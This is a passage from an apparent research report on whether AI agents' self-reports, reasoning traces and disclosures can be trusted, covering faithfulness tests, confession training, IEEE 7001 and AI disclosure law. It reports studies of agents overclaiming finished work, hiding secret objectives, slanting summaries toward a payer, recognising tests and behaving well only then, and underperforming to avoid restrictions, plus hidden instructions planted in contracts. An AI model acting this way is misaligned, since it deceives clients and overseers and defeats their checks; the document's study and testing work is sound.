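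These results seem to conflict with the training study, in which small models learned about their own abilities. This may be partly because those models had feedback on thousands of questions, while most of the models in *Strangers to Themselves* had no such training. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved for the kind of question in the training data, but the training also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training.

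How accurately a model reports on itself may also depend on the kind of question. Whether it can solve the problem in front of it may depend on information it is already processing, but no single conversation contains information about how often it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar propose roughly this distinction, though they have not tested it directly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) is more optimistic and interprets earlier introspection experiments as showing that models have privileged access to information about themselves. Both could be right if that access covers only what a model is doing at the moment.

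### Whether written reasoning reveals what drove the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text showed what determined the answer, a caller could spot a bad motive before the agent acted on it. Researchers call this reasoning "faithful" when it reflects how the model reached its answer.

In the best-known test, a researcher adds a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C without mentioning the hint in its reasoning, it has left out a cause of its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently did this.

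*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several other tests, which alter the reasoning instead of the question. A researcher can ask for an answer with no reasoning, or replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning. A researcher can also insert a mistake into the reasoning, which should affect the answer if the model is using the reasoning. The first of the two papers says such tests have found larger models' reasoning less faithful, while the second says they have generally found it more faithful.

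How faithful a model's written reasoning is probably depends more on the difficulty of the task than on the size of the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model that cannot do a long calculation without writing down the intermediate steps has to write down steps it uses. On an easy question, it may settle on an answer early and keep writing anyway. This is only partly reassuring for a caller worried about the model's motives, because the model can slant a summary without doing a long calculation.

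*Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though the experiment used only hints that appealed to a user's opinion. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well someone reading the reasoning can detect what matters. For example, an agent's reasoning about a contract may be accurate in every sentence but omit who is paying. Monitorability varied sharply between families of models, so a finding about one developer's model may not apply to another's. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable.

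*Position* (2026) describes a test that is closer to what a caller needs. The tester changes the factor that the model's reasoning presented as decisive and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. For example, if the summarising agent's stated reason for omitting a clause is that the clause has a small value, a tester can raise the value from $1,000 to $1 million and run the agent again. If the agent still omits the clause, the stated reason was not the real one, or at least not the whole reason.

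### Training models to admit misconduct

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to make a model disclose an objective it had been told to hide. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half, the model answered a factual question wrongly and admitted the mistake when asked. In the other half, it answered correctly and confirmed that it had.

They then gave it a secret objective and longer tasks of 20 to 150 turns. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors while using only American Airlines, even though this was far more expensive. They instructed it to keep the objective confidential. Afterwards, the researchers asked it whether it had a hidden objective, and asked the same of copies that had none.

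Practice in admitting errors about school subjects carried over, strikingly, to admitting secret instructions. The original model never admitted to having such instructions. The retrained model nearly always did, and it falsely admitted to having them at most 1% of the time. Detection rose from 0 to 0.98 on the researchers' measure, which combines missed cases and false alarms. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

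However, the objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat text it could read. It revealed the instruction whether or not it had followed it. The experiment did not test whether the model could report an objective that emerged from training, which would not be written anywhere. Retraining also left the model just as able to pursue the secret objective and evade a monitor.

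Even a 1% rate of false admissions would be a problem if hidden objectives were rare. If one agent in 1,000 had a hidden objective, questioning them all would produce about ten false admissions for each true one. An admission would then justify investigating the agent, but not removing it from use.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different method, tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report on which instructions it should have followed and whether it did. During training, a second system scores the report only for honesty. Nothing in the report affects the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a violation.

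One request was for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, and some of the counts were false. It acknowledged in its report that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it 4.4% of the time. OpenAI's wording suggests this is a share of all answers, so the share of violations the model failed to admit depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of its answers, and 44% if it did so in a tenth. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not recognised.

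In another experiment, OpenAI trained both the answers and the reports with a weak judge that the model could fool. The answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the judge, but the reports became more accurate. OpenAI argues that this happened because a true account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a convincing false one. This may not hold for a more capable model or a misdeed that leaves little evidence, and OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept.

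Training for honesty could also make a model worse at its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training honest reporting into a separate set of weights that is switched off while the model does its main task.

### Telling honest error from deception

A false self-report is an honest error if the agent lacked the information to give a true one, and deception if the agent had that information but gave a false report because it served some aim. Honest errors call for better information, such as test results, records of past work or training in self-assessment. A deceptive agent already has accurate information, so deception calls for changes to what training rewards and for checks that do not rely on the agent's word.

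Reports of finished work help to separate the two, because they can be checked against a log of what the agent did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files and report how they had done the review. Each set was small enough for the model to process at once. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to that file.

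Even by that standard, the agents covered every file in only 366 of 1,140 runs. In the other 774, they admitted the gap 152 times, left it unmentioned 213 times and claimed a complete review 409 times. They therefore misled the reader in 80% of the incomplete reviews, with rates ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects planted by the researchers about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

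Ignorance is a poor explanation for the inaccurate reports, since the agents had access to records of their own actions. That does not prove they intended to deceive. An agent might write "I reviewed all the files" because reviews usually contain such a sentence, without checking whether it had done so. Smyth and colleagues deliberately avoid judging intent and ask only whether the reported work took place. Whatever the cause, the caller's remedy is to compare the report with the log.

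Similar problems occur in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). In one conversation, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every command it was supposed to run. This looks more like an honest error, because the agent had made the change but had not tested it. A detection system built on GPT-6 Astra compared each report with the agent's records and agreed closely with human judgements about which reports were unfaithful.

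When no log can verify a model's answer, a researcher can test whether the answer changes when honesty is less awkward. In one test in *Strangers to Themselves*, models consistently denied that they or any other named model would do something harmful, but gave varied and more informative answers about AI agents in general. They evidently had some relevant information that they did not give when asked about named models. Blandfort and Pawar still could not fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

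The distinction also means that training a model to admit mistakes helps only when the model knows about them and would otherwise withhold that information. The agent in the contract case did not recognise that its summary was wrong, so even with such training it would probably have reported, sincerely, that it had followed every instruction.

### What would justify relying on a self-report

A convincing experiment on capability would use contracts unlike those in the agent's training. The agent would estimate its chance of summarising each one successfully, and experts would then grade the summaries. The estimates would have to roughly match the agent's actual success rates. They would also have to be more accurate than forecasts by an outsider who knew only the length of each contract and how other agents had done. Without that comparison, a good result might show only that the agent can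 recognise a long contract.

To test whether an agent reports its goals accurately, researchers would have to know those goals in advance. They could train some copies of an agent to favour the paying party, without mentioning this in the instructions, and leave other copies unchanged. Interviewers who did not know which copies had been altered would then question all of them. The result would be persuasive if the altered copies disclosed the tendency and the unaltered ones did not, even when disclosure would lose the agent the job.

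Good results, like an agent's clean record, would not rule out rare exceptions. Even if 300 altered copies all disclosed the tendency, about 1% of such copies could still conceal it. The experiment also assumes that the agents cannot tell the interview from ordinary work.

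## How an assessment can determine what must be disclosed

An agent's account of itself is often wrong, so somebody else has to test it. The tester first has to know what to test for, and a general demand for transparency is too vague to settle that. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI included transparency, more than any other principle, but adds that such guidelines define it vaguely and in different ways. A provider told only to "be transparent" about its contract summariser could claim to have complied by publishing a user manual, its source code or an error rate.

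*Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems* reviews 28 studies, 19 of which refer to legal or ethical frameworks, but few trace what they measure to a specific obligation. Doing so requires researchers to identify who will use the information, what they will decide with it, and what evidence could change that decision.

### The levels in IEEE 7001

Winfield and colleagues described a draft of IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). As far as they knew, it was the first attempt at a standard on transparency. The standard covers all kinds of autonomous systems, from care robots to chatbots. It defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in the system. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form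 the recipient can understand.

The standard has separate requirements for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Every defined level above 0 is a requirement that a system either meets or does not, so the tester only has to check whether the feature is there. The table gives shortened versions of two scales, as they apply to robots.

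| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | The same log in a standard format, with the robot's main decisions |
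| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for displaying the log |

Each level for investigators adds to the one before it, while a designer can offer users the simulation instead of the manual. For the contract summariser, level 2 for investigators might mean a log of the contracts and instructions it received and the summaries it returned. At level 3, the log would also include the summariser's decision to hand the cross-references to another agent.

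The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time would already offer and made each higher level harder to meet. In 2021, levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models have since made them easy to meet on paper, because a chatbot will answer almost any question about what it would do. The difficulty now is establishing whether the answers are true, since models have often predicted their own conduct poorly. The standard's definition requires honesty, but a tester who only confirms that the function exists has not checked for it.

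### Assessing a system and specifying one

People can apply the standard's levels to an existing system in a System Transparency Assessment. Winfield and colleagues work through one for RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot that runs over the internet. An earlier study of its ethical risks found, among other things, that a child might come to believe the bear cared for them, that hackers could get into it, and that nobody could investigate an accident because the bear kept no log. Winfield and colleagues assume that the maker has since added one.

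| Group | Level met | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual that warns parents about the risks, and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes up |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A certificate under the European standard for electric toys, with descriptions of the system and its validation |
| Accident investigators | 2 | The data log |
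| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can read |

The assessment gives no overall score. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and a user manual is enough for that, so Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to state only that a product complies. The assessment also doesn't determine whether these levels are high enough for a toy that talks to children. That depends on the harm the toy could do, and they would use an ethical risk assessment to decide.

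The second process, a System Transparency Specification, sets the levels before anyone builds the system. In the example, a fictional company called nextVac wants to sell robot vacuum cleaners to hospitals. It specifies level 3 for accident investigators, so the robot must log its main decisions. It leaves out levels 4 and 5 on the grounds that the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

Writing down the reason for leaving something out is probably the most useful part of the exercise, because a critic can then dispute that reason. The makers of an agent built on a language model could not give nextVac's reason, since their agent can do many things, including hiring other agents its designers have never heard of. Specifying early also matters because investigators cannot recreate a log after an accident if nobody built one in.

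A specification for the contract summariser would have to add the planner as a recipient, because all five of the standard's groups consist of people. It would also have to add an error rate, because none of the levels for users requires one. The summariser could have an excellent manual and answer every "what if" question, and the planner would still have no information about how often the summariser mixes up the parties to a contract.

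### What has happened to the standard since

IEEE (2022) published the final version in March of that year. In December 2025 it was still active, and its working group had no projects under way. A catalogue entry listed no amendments in June 2026. Winfield and colleagues had hoped it would lead to standards with more precise requirements for particular fields, such as vehicles and healthcare. Level 3 for investigators requires a standard log format, and they had also pointed out that there was none for robots in general. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) proposes a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder.

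Some researchers have used IEEE 7001 to design experiments. In Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024), *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, 146 people asked a robot for advice in a mock hardware store. In one of five versions, the researchers put up explanatory signs that followed the standard. A hidden operator chose the robot's words and gestures in every version, so the data can help show how people react to such signs, but not whether they describe an autonomous system accurately.

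*Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025) instead measures transparency by what people perceive, using a 26-statement questionnaire developed with 1,223 participants. The statements cover how hard a robot's behaviour is to read, how well the robot explains itself and how predictable it is. The questionnaire would reveal when nobody can follow a manual that an IEEE 7001 assessment might pass. But a robot that gave simple, false explanations might also score well, so neither method can replace comparing what people were told with what the system does.

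Winfield and colleagues acknowledge the standard's limits. The drafters disagreed over whether a plain log is enough or whether the system should interpret it, since interpretation can introduce errors. They worried that explanations make people overconfident, and that an explanation from RoboTED might reveal private facts about the child. They also found it hard to write requirements and tests when they could not foresee how people would want to use the information. For capability, at least, starting from the decision the information is meant to inform solves this last problem.

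### A capability requirement with numbers

Suppose a user should check an agent's summaries if the agent is right less than 90% of the time, and otherwise accept them. A tester gives the agent 100 contracts for which lawyers have already agreed on a correct summary, and the agent gets 91 right.

The score of 0.91 is just above the 0.90 threshold, and another 100 contracts would probably give a different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. Here it runs from about 0.84 to 0.95. The agent's true reliability could easily be above or below 0.90, so the score is not enough to decide whether to check.

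For other users it does. Someone with less at stake, who should check only below 0.80, can accept the summaries because the whole interval is above that. Someone who needs 0.99 should check everything. Users therefore need the result itself, because a label such as "passed" or "reliable" would help only those who happened to share the tester's threshold.

More tests narrow the interval, but slowly. The number of tasks needed for a margin *m* on either side of a score *p* is roughly

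*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

For a score of 0.91 and a margin of one percentage point, this comes to about 3,100.

| Tasks | Approximate margin on a score of 91% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.6 points |
| 400 | 2.8 points |
| 1,600 | 1.4 points |
| 3,100 | 1.0 point |

Even then, the interval would be only just above 0.90, and the tests may not be worth their cost. If each test cost $10 to write and grade, 3,100 of them would cost $31,000. A user who learned that the agent was right exactly 91% of the time would save $1 a summary by accepting its work, which would lose $9 on average, instead of checking it for $10. The tests would therefore pay for themselves after 31,000 summaries. A provider with thousands of customers might reach that number, but a single law firm probably would not. An agent that scored 95% would need only about 140 tasks to show that it was above the threshold. Tests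 are most expensive for agents close to the threshold, where a wrong decision also costs the least.

### What the tester did with the hundred contracts

Dividing the test results into groups often helps more than running more tests. Suppose 70 of the 100 contracts were short and 30 were long, and the agent summarized 69 of the short ones and 22 of the long ones correctly. The interval for short contracts runs from 0.92 to nearly 1, and for long ones from 0.56 to 0.86. The user should therefore accept the summaries of short contracts and check those of long ones, even though the combined results left the overall question open.

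The tester should choose the groups before seeing the results, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing 100 contracts will find one that makes the agent look better than it is. Repeating the test creates a similar problem. An agent with a true accuracy of 85% has about a 6% chance of scoring 91 or more on one set of 100 contracts. If its provider tries ten fresh sets and publishes only the best result, the chance of publishing a score of 91 or more rises to about 43%. Readers would then overestimate the agent's accuracy, even though the score is genuine.

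The interval also accounts only for chance in which contracts were sampled. It does not account for grading mistakes. If the graders overlooked one bad summary in five, a score of 91 would correspond to a reliability of about 0.89. The interval also does not cover contracts unlike those in the sample, so even a precise result from a hundred supply contracts in one industry is little evidence of reliability on a merger agreement.

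Each of these problems corresponds to something the disclosure has to contain.

| Item | An example | What readers cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Summaries of indemnification clauses in English-language supply contracts | Whether the result applies to their own contract |
| Sample | 100 contracts chosen at random, 70 short and 30 long; one run; two lawyers graded each summary | Whether the provider picked easy contracts or its best run |
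| Result and margin | 91 right (0.84 to 0.95), with separate figures for short and long contracts | Whether the agent clears their own threshold |
| Version | Model 3.2, with the same instructions and tools as in the test | Whether they are dealing with the agent that took the test |
| Expiry date | Thirty days, or earlier if the version changes | Whether the result is still current |

Mittal's capability descriptor already includes most of these items, although readers must work out the margin from the size of the benchmark. The thirty-day expiry date is a judgement rather than a result of the sampling arithmetic, because it depends on how often the provider changes the agent and how quickly the contracts change.

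Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, would add two more. Writing about the security of AI agents, Dykstra argues that people will never fully understand these systems and should instead make the limits of their understanding explicit. Of the six conditions Dykstra sets, three match items in the table: stated assumptions, evidence that others can inspect, and upkeep as the system changes. Two others are missing from it, namely a list of what remains unknown and a named person or organisation responsible for the claim. For the summariser, the list of unknowns might include contracts under foreign law and scanned documents. (The sixth condition is that people can act on the information, which the threshold takes care of here.)

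The wording also matters if software will read the disclosure. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union (2026)* recommends fixed fields and a controlled vocabulary so that programs can compare entries. If one provider counts anything over 20 pages as a long contract and another anything over 200, a planner that compares their figures for long contracts will make errors.

### Testing for vulnerabilities

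A capability test estimates how well an agent does on average, over contracts that were not chosen to make it fail. An attacker would choose contracts for that purpose, so to measure vulnerability the tester has to imitate an attacker, for example by hiding instructions in contracts and counting how often the agent obeys them.

One successful attack proves that an agent has a weakness, but failed attacks prove much less. An agent that resists all 300 planted instructions in a test could still obey about 1% of such instructions, and even that estimate assumes the 300 are a random sample. Attackers do not draw at random from the tester's list, and they can keep trying. If an agent obeys one attempt in 200, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Dykstra points out that defenders are uncertain about the whole system, while an attacker has to find only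 one way in.

The disclosure should therefore report both the results and how the testing was done, including what kinds of attack the testers tried, how many times, for how long, and whether they could see the agent's instructions. "Outside testers made 2,000 attempts of seven kinds over two weeks, and three succeeded" is more useful to a buyer than "No known vulnerabilities", which may mean only that nobody looked. The full list of successful attacks should go to the provider first, as with any unfixed security flaw.

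Testers can also look for weaknesses that can cause failures without an attacker. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in fields such as power grids and vehicles, recommends stress tests and cases at the boundary of what a system is meant to handle. It describes a practice from vehicle safety in which engineers define the conditions a system is built for, and the system must detect when it has left them and fall back on something safe. A summariser could do the same by declining a contract longer than any in its tests, which a tester can easily check by sending it one.

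### Comparing plans with actions

A tester can assess disclosures of intention by having the agent state its plan before each job and then comparing the plan with a log of what the agent did. The comparison should focus on steps that matter to the caller, such as delegating work, spending money, sending data elsewhere or doing something irreversible.

For example, an agent might do 200 jobs and announce in 25 of them that it will delegate part of the work. It might then delegate work in 24 of those 25 jobs, and in 6 others without announcing it.

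| | Delegated | Did not delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Announced that it would | 24 | 1 |
| Made no announcement | 6 | 169 |

An announcement is therefore almost always correct. But one delegation in five is unannounced, and a planner that receives no announcement still faces about a 3% chance that a stranger will handle its contract. The disclosure should include both figures, because an agent could avoid false announcements by never making any.

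The log has to come from the software that runs the agent, because a log written by the agent is just another self-report. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* proposes that when an AI system can act through tools, the log should record which tools it used, with what settings, and what they returned. This record resembles level 2 or 3 for accident investigators in IEEE 7001. Level 4 adds the reasons for each decision, which is less reliable for a language model because the recorded reasons may be text the model produced rather than what drove the decision.

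This method is weaker than a capability test in one respect, because the agent has some control over what counts as a match. A plan to "complete the review using appropriate resources" fits almost anything the agent does next. Requiring the agent to name the tools, other agents and spending limit in advance solves much of this problem. Agents also have good reasons to change plans, for instance when a helper is unavailable, so a fair test would accept any change the agent announces before acting on it.

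### Varying the situation to find the goal

Goals are harder to test because logs don't record them. A tester can instead vary the circumstances, and the most informative changes are those that should not affect behavior.

To test whether the summariser favours whoever pays, a tester could have it summarise each of 100 contracts twice, changing only which party is the paying client. Lawyers who do not know who paid then judge whether the two summaries lean in different directions. Suppose 78 pairs show no difference, 18 lean towards the payer and 4 lean away. If the payer had no influence, at least 18 of the 22 differing pairs would lean towards the payer in only about one in 460 such experiments. The summariser evidently responds to who is paying, whatever it states about its aims.

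*From Principles to Practice* describes a related technique, metamorphic testing, for software that classifies satellite images. Testers write down relationships that must hold in the physical world, such as that a field with dense vegetation all year cannot be bare soil, and count how often the software's output violates them. They don't need to know the right answer for each image. Similarly, a tester can swap the names of two companies throughout a contract and check that the summary changes only in the names, without needing a lawyer to write a correct summary.

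The result supports a statement like "changing the payer altered the slant in 22 of 100 pairs", which is narrower than "this agent's goal is accuracy". Testers can discover only the influences they think to vary, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Six factors with two settings each give 64 situations, and ten give 1,024. Some situations are also hard to stage, such as one in which an agent could gain a lot by betraying its client and has good reason to believe nobody will find out. A client would most want to know the agent's goal in that situation.

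### When the agent can recognise the test

All four methods assume that the agent behaves in the test as it does at work. There is good reason to doubt this for current language models. Researchers have found that models can distinguish evaluations from ordinary use, and developers have described in their safety reports models that remark in their written reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. The frequency of these remarks varies between models and tests, and a model that makes none may still have noticed that the scenario looks artificial.

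A larger sample does not help if the summariser can recognise tests. Suppose it slants 20% of its real summaries towards the payer, but recognises nine tests out of ten and stays neutral in those. Testers will find slanting in about 2% of cases. With 3,100 tests, they could report that figure with a margin of half a percentage point, though the rate in real use is still 20%. In terms of the games in which programs read one another, the agent has a deviation that the test cannot detect.

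When an agent can tell it is being tested, tests of its intentions and goals become less reliable, because a badly motivated agent would also behave well while observed. Capability tests are affected less, because an agent that wants the work usually has good reason to do its best whether or not it is being tested. However, an agent that expected a high score to bring tighter restrictions might do worse on purpose. Providers can also exploit recognizable tests by sending them to a better model.

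Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real past jobs and mixing them in with live work. Where possible, it is better to replace tests with audits of randomly chosen finished jobs. The agent cannot tell which jobs will be audited, because auditors choose them only after the work is done. An agent might still behave well only because it knows that audits happen, but its clients would still get good work. However, auditors have to read clients' confidential contracts, they find harm only after it has occurred, and a random selection will rarely include the one job in 10,000 where the stakes were high.

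An assessment should at least state which of these methods the testers used and whether they looked for signs that the AI system recognized it was being tested. If the rate of slanting is 2% in tests and 15% in audited work, readers should rely on the audit figure.

### The objection that assessment rewards box-ticking

A fixed list of requirements gives providers a reason to satisfy the list rather than its purpose. In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) collected 382 questions from five well-known frameworks for assessing AI risks and reduced them to 245, most of which take a yes or no answer. They warn that such questions can foster a "checkbox mentality" in which the right documents exist but are of poor quality.

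A provider asked whether it has tested for hidden instructions can truthfully answer yes even if it only planted three in one afternoon. Scoring can make this worse. *From Principles to Practice* measures documentation by the share of required fields that contain something substantive, so a provider could get full marks for a card on which every figure was out of date.

Lee and colleagues reply that an answer should come with evidence and a measure of its quality. That seems right, but somebody still has to judge the evidence. In an earlier review of 16 frameworks, they found that most relied on assessors' subjective opinions. *From Principles to Practice* partly addresses this problem by pairing the documentation score with metamorphic tests, which a provider cannot pass by filling in a form.

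The objection is strongest against requirements that something exist, such as a manual or a policy. It is weaker against requirements to report a result, because a result can be bad. A provider that must publish how often its agent delegated without warning cannot meet the requirement just by writing well. It can still manipulate the number, but this takes more effort and leaves traces an auditor can look for, such as a test set much easier than the clients' contracts. Regulators and buyers can also drop any item that never affects a decision.

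### The objection that tests miss interactions

Agents that pass their tests separately can fail together. For example, the summariser might mark doubtful clauses with footnotes, and the planner might remove footnotes when it assembles the final document. Lawyers grading the summariser's work would see the warnings and approve the summaries. The planner would also pass its own test on ordinary documents. But the client would receive a summary with no warnings about the doubtful clauses.

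Al-Refai and colleagues accept the objection and want testers to assess the reliability of each agent and the communication and delegation between agents. Testing the whole chain as one system is good advice for a company that always uses the same three agents, but it works less well for a planner that picks its helpers from a registry. Twenty agents can form 6,840 chains of three. If each agent's model changes every 30 days, a chain of three will have a model change every ten days on average, which will make the test of that chain out of date.

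Testing the handovers between agents is more practical than testing every combination of agents. Each agent's disclosure could state what it needs from the agent before it and what the next one must preserve, such as "warnings appear as footnotes; do not remove them". A tester can then check each agent against those conditions. This would have caught the lost footnotes, but not problems nobody had thought to write a condition for, such as several agents raising a price together or passing messages their operators never intended.

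For those problems, an assessment before use is probably the wrong tool, and someone has to watch the agents at work. The planner's operator is usually best placed to do this, since each helper's provider sees only its own part of the job. The operator can keep a log of the whole chain and have a lawyer read a random sample of finished reviews. It can also disclose to the client which combinations of agents anyone has tested together.

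## What laws now require and what developers disclose

None of the main laws on AI disclosure requires the planner's operator to tell its client which agents it used or whether anyone tested them together. Most duties fall on companies that build large models. Those companies report to authorities, to businesses that build on their models, or to the public, so someone deciding whether to rely on one contract summary receives very little information.

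### What the European Union requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to informing the person dealing with an AI system. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems meant to deal directly with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The article also covers the marking of AI-generated content. Someone told only that a system is an AI still doesn't know how reliable it is or what its aims are.

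Article 53 has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models, which other companies can build into many products. A provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. If the company selling the contract summariser rents its model from a provider, the company is entitled to that information, but its customers are not. The model's provider must also publish a summary of the training data.

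Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. Providers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial attacks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The full evaluation results go to the authority rather than the public.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each such model, and the public sees at most a summary. They must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The code is unusual in dealing with goals. It lists resistance to having goals changed and collusion with other AI systems among the tendencies signatories should consider.

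Article 13, in another part of the Act, contains the duty that would help users most. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems to tell the organisations using them what accuracy to expect, how it was measured and which circumstances could reduce it. This is close to the fuller registry entry Mittal proposed. But the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. A tool that summarises commercial contracts would probably not count as high-risk anyway, since the listed uses are in areas such as hiring, credit and assisting courts.

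### What American states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. Every covered developer must publish a short report with each new model, stating its intended uses and restrictions. The larger developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise the results of their risk assessments, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

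A risk is "catastrophic" here if, roughly, a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that confuses the parties to a contract falls far below that threshold. The law does touch on intentions by requiring developers to report to the state if a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This requirement doesn't cover deception during a test designed to provoke it.

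SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The prospect of a public lawsuit may deter developers more than the fine.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Its main duties do not apply until the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has its own measure on frontier developers, SB 315.

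| Law | In force in December 2026 | What it covers | Who receives it | Must an assessment support it? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | None of the four matters, only that a system is an AI | People dealing with the system | No | Mainly national authorities |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Yes | Capabilities and limitations | Authorities on request, and companies building on the model | The provider documents its own tests | The AI Office |
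| AI Act, Article 55, and the code | Yes, though the code is voluntary | Dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities; under the code, also tendencies related to goals | The AI Office, with some summaries for the public | Yes, and under the code usually with outside evaluators | The AI Office, which can test models itself |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Catastrophic risks, safeguards and some deception by models | The public and the state's emergency office | Large developers summarise their own assessments | The attorney general |
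| New York RAISE Act | No, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | The public and the state | Similar to California's | The attorney general and a new state office |

Most of this checking happens after something has gone wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The attorney general alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If so, the public had been judging the company on a small part of its record.

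### No duty between agents

None of these laws requires AI agents to disclose anything to each other. Article 50 protects people, and Article 53 gives information to companies. A planner could download a developer's published report, but the report would describe the model, and the planner needs to know about the whole agent, which combines the model with instructions, tools and perhaps other agents. Ordinary misrepresentation law may apply to a false agent card, but it would not require anyone to publish an error rate.

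Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, describe a wider mismatch between existing rules and AI agents. The rules assume a human user, separate transactions and software that changes little, while agents act across systems and over long periods. They propose recording where each agent came from, what it was authorised to do and how that authority passed from one agent to the next. In the contract case, this record would help an investigator find out who had delegated the indemnification clauses to whom. It would be less useful to the planner when choosing a helper, unless the planner could also see how earlier jobs had turned out.

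### What the makers of agents publish

Where the law requires little, disclosure depends on what developers choose to publish. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 agents as they stood at the end of 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. Each agent had to act with little supervision, handle general tasks, be usable without programming, and have either many users or a prominent developer. For each one, they looked for 45 pieces of information in public documents, websites and demonstrations. A second annotator reviewed every entry.

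They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or 17%. On safety, testing and social impact, they found nothing for 135 of 240, or 56%.

| What the developer made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A system card or similar report about the agent itself | 4 |
| Results of internal safety tests | At most 5 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |
| Whether the agent tells people by default that it is an AI | At most 9 |

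Developers thus publish capability results more often than safety results, though they publish neither very often. Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in one. The business platform HubSpot stated that an outside firm had tried to break into its agents, but HubSpot did not publish the method or the results.

Some agents also hide what they are from the websites they visit. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers, making their traffic resemble human traffic. Seven published stable identifiers that a site could check. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so a website could confirm where they came from.

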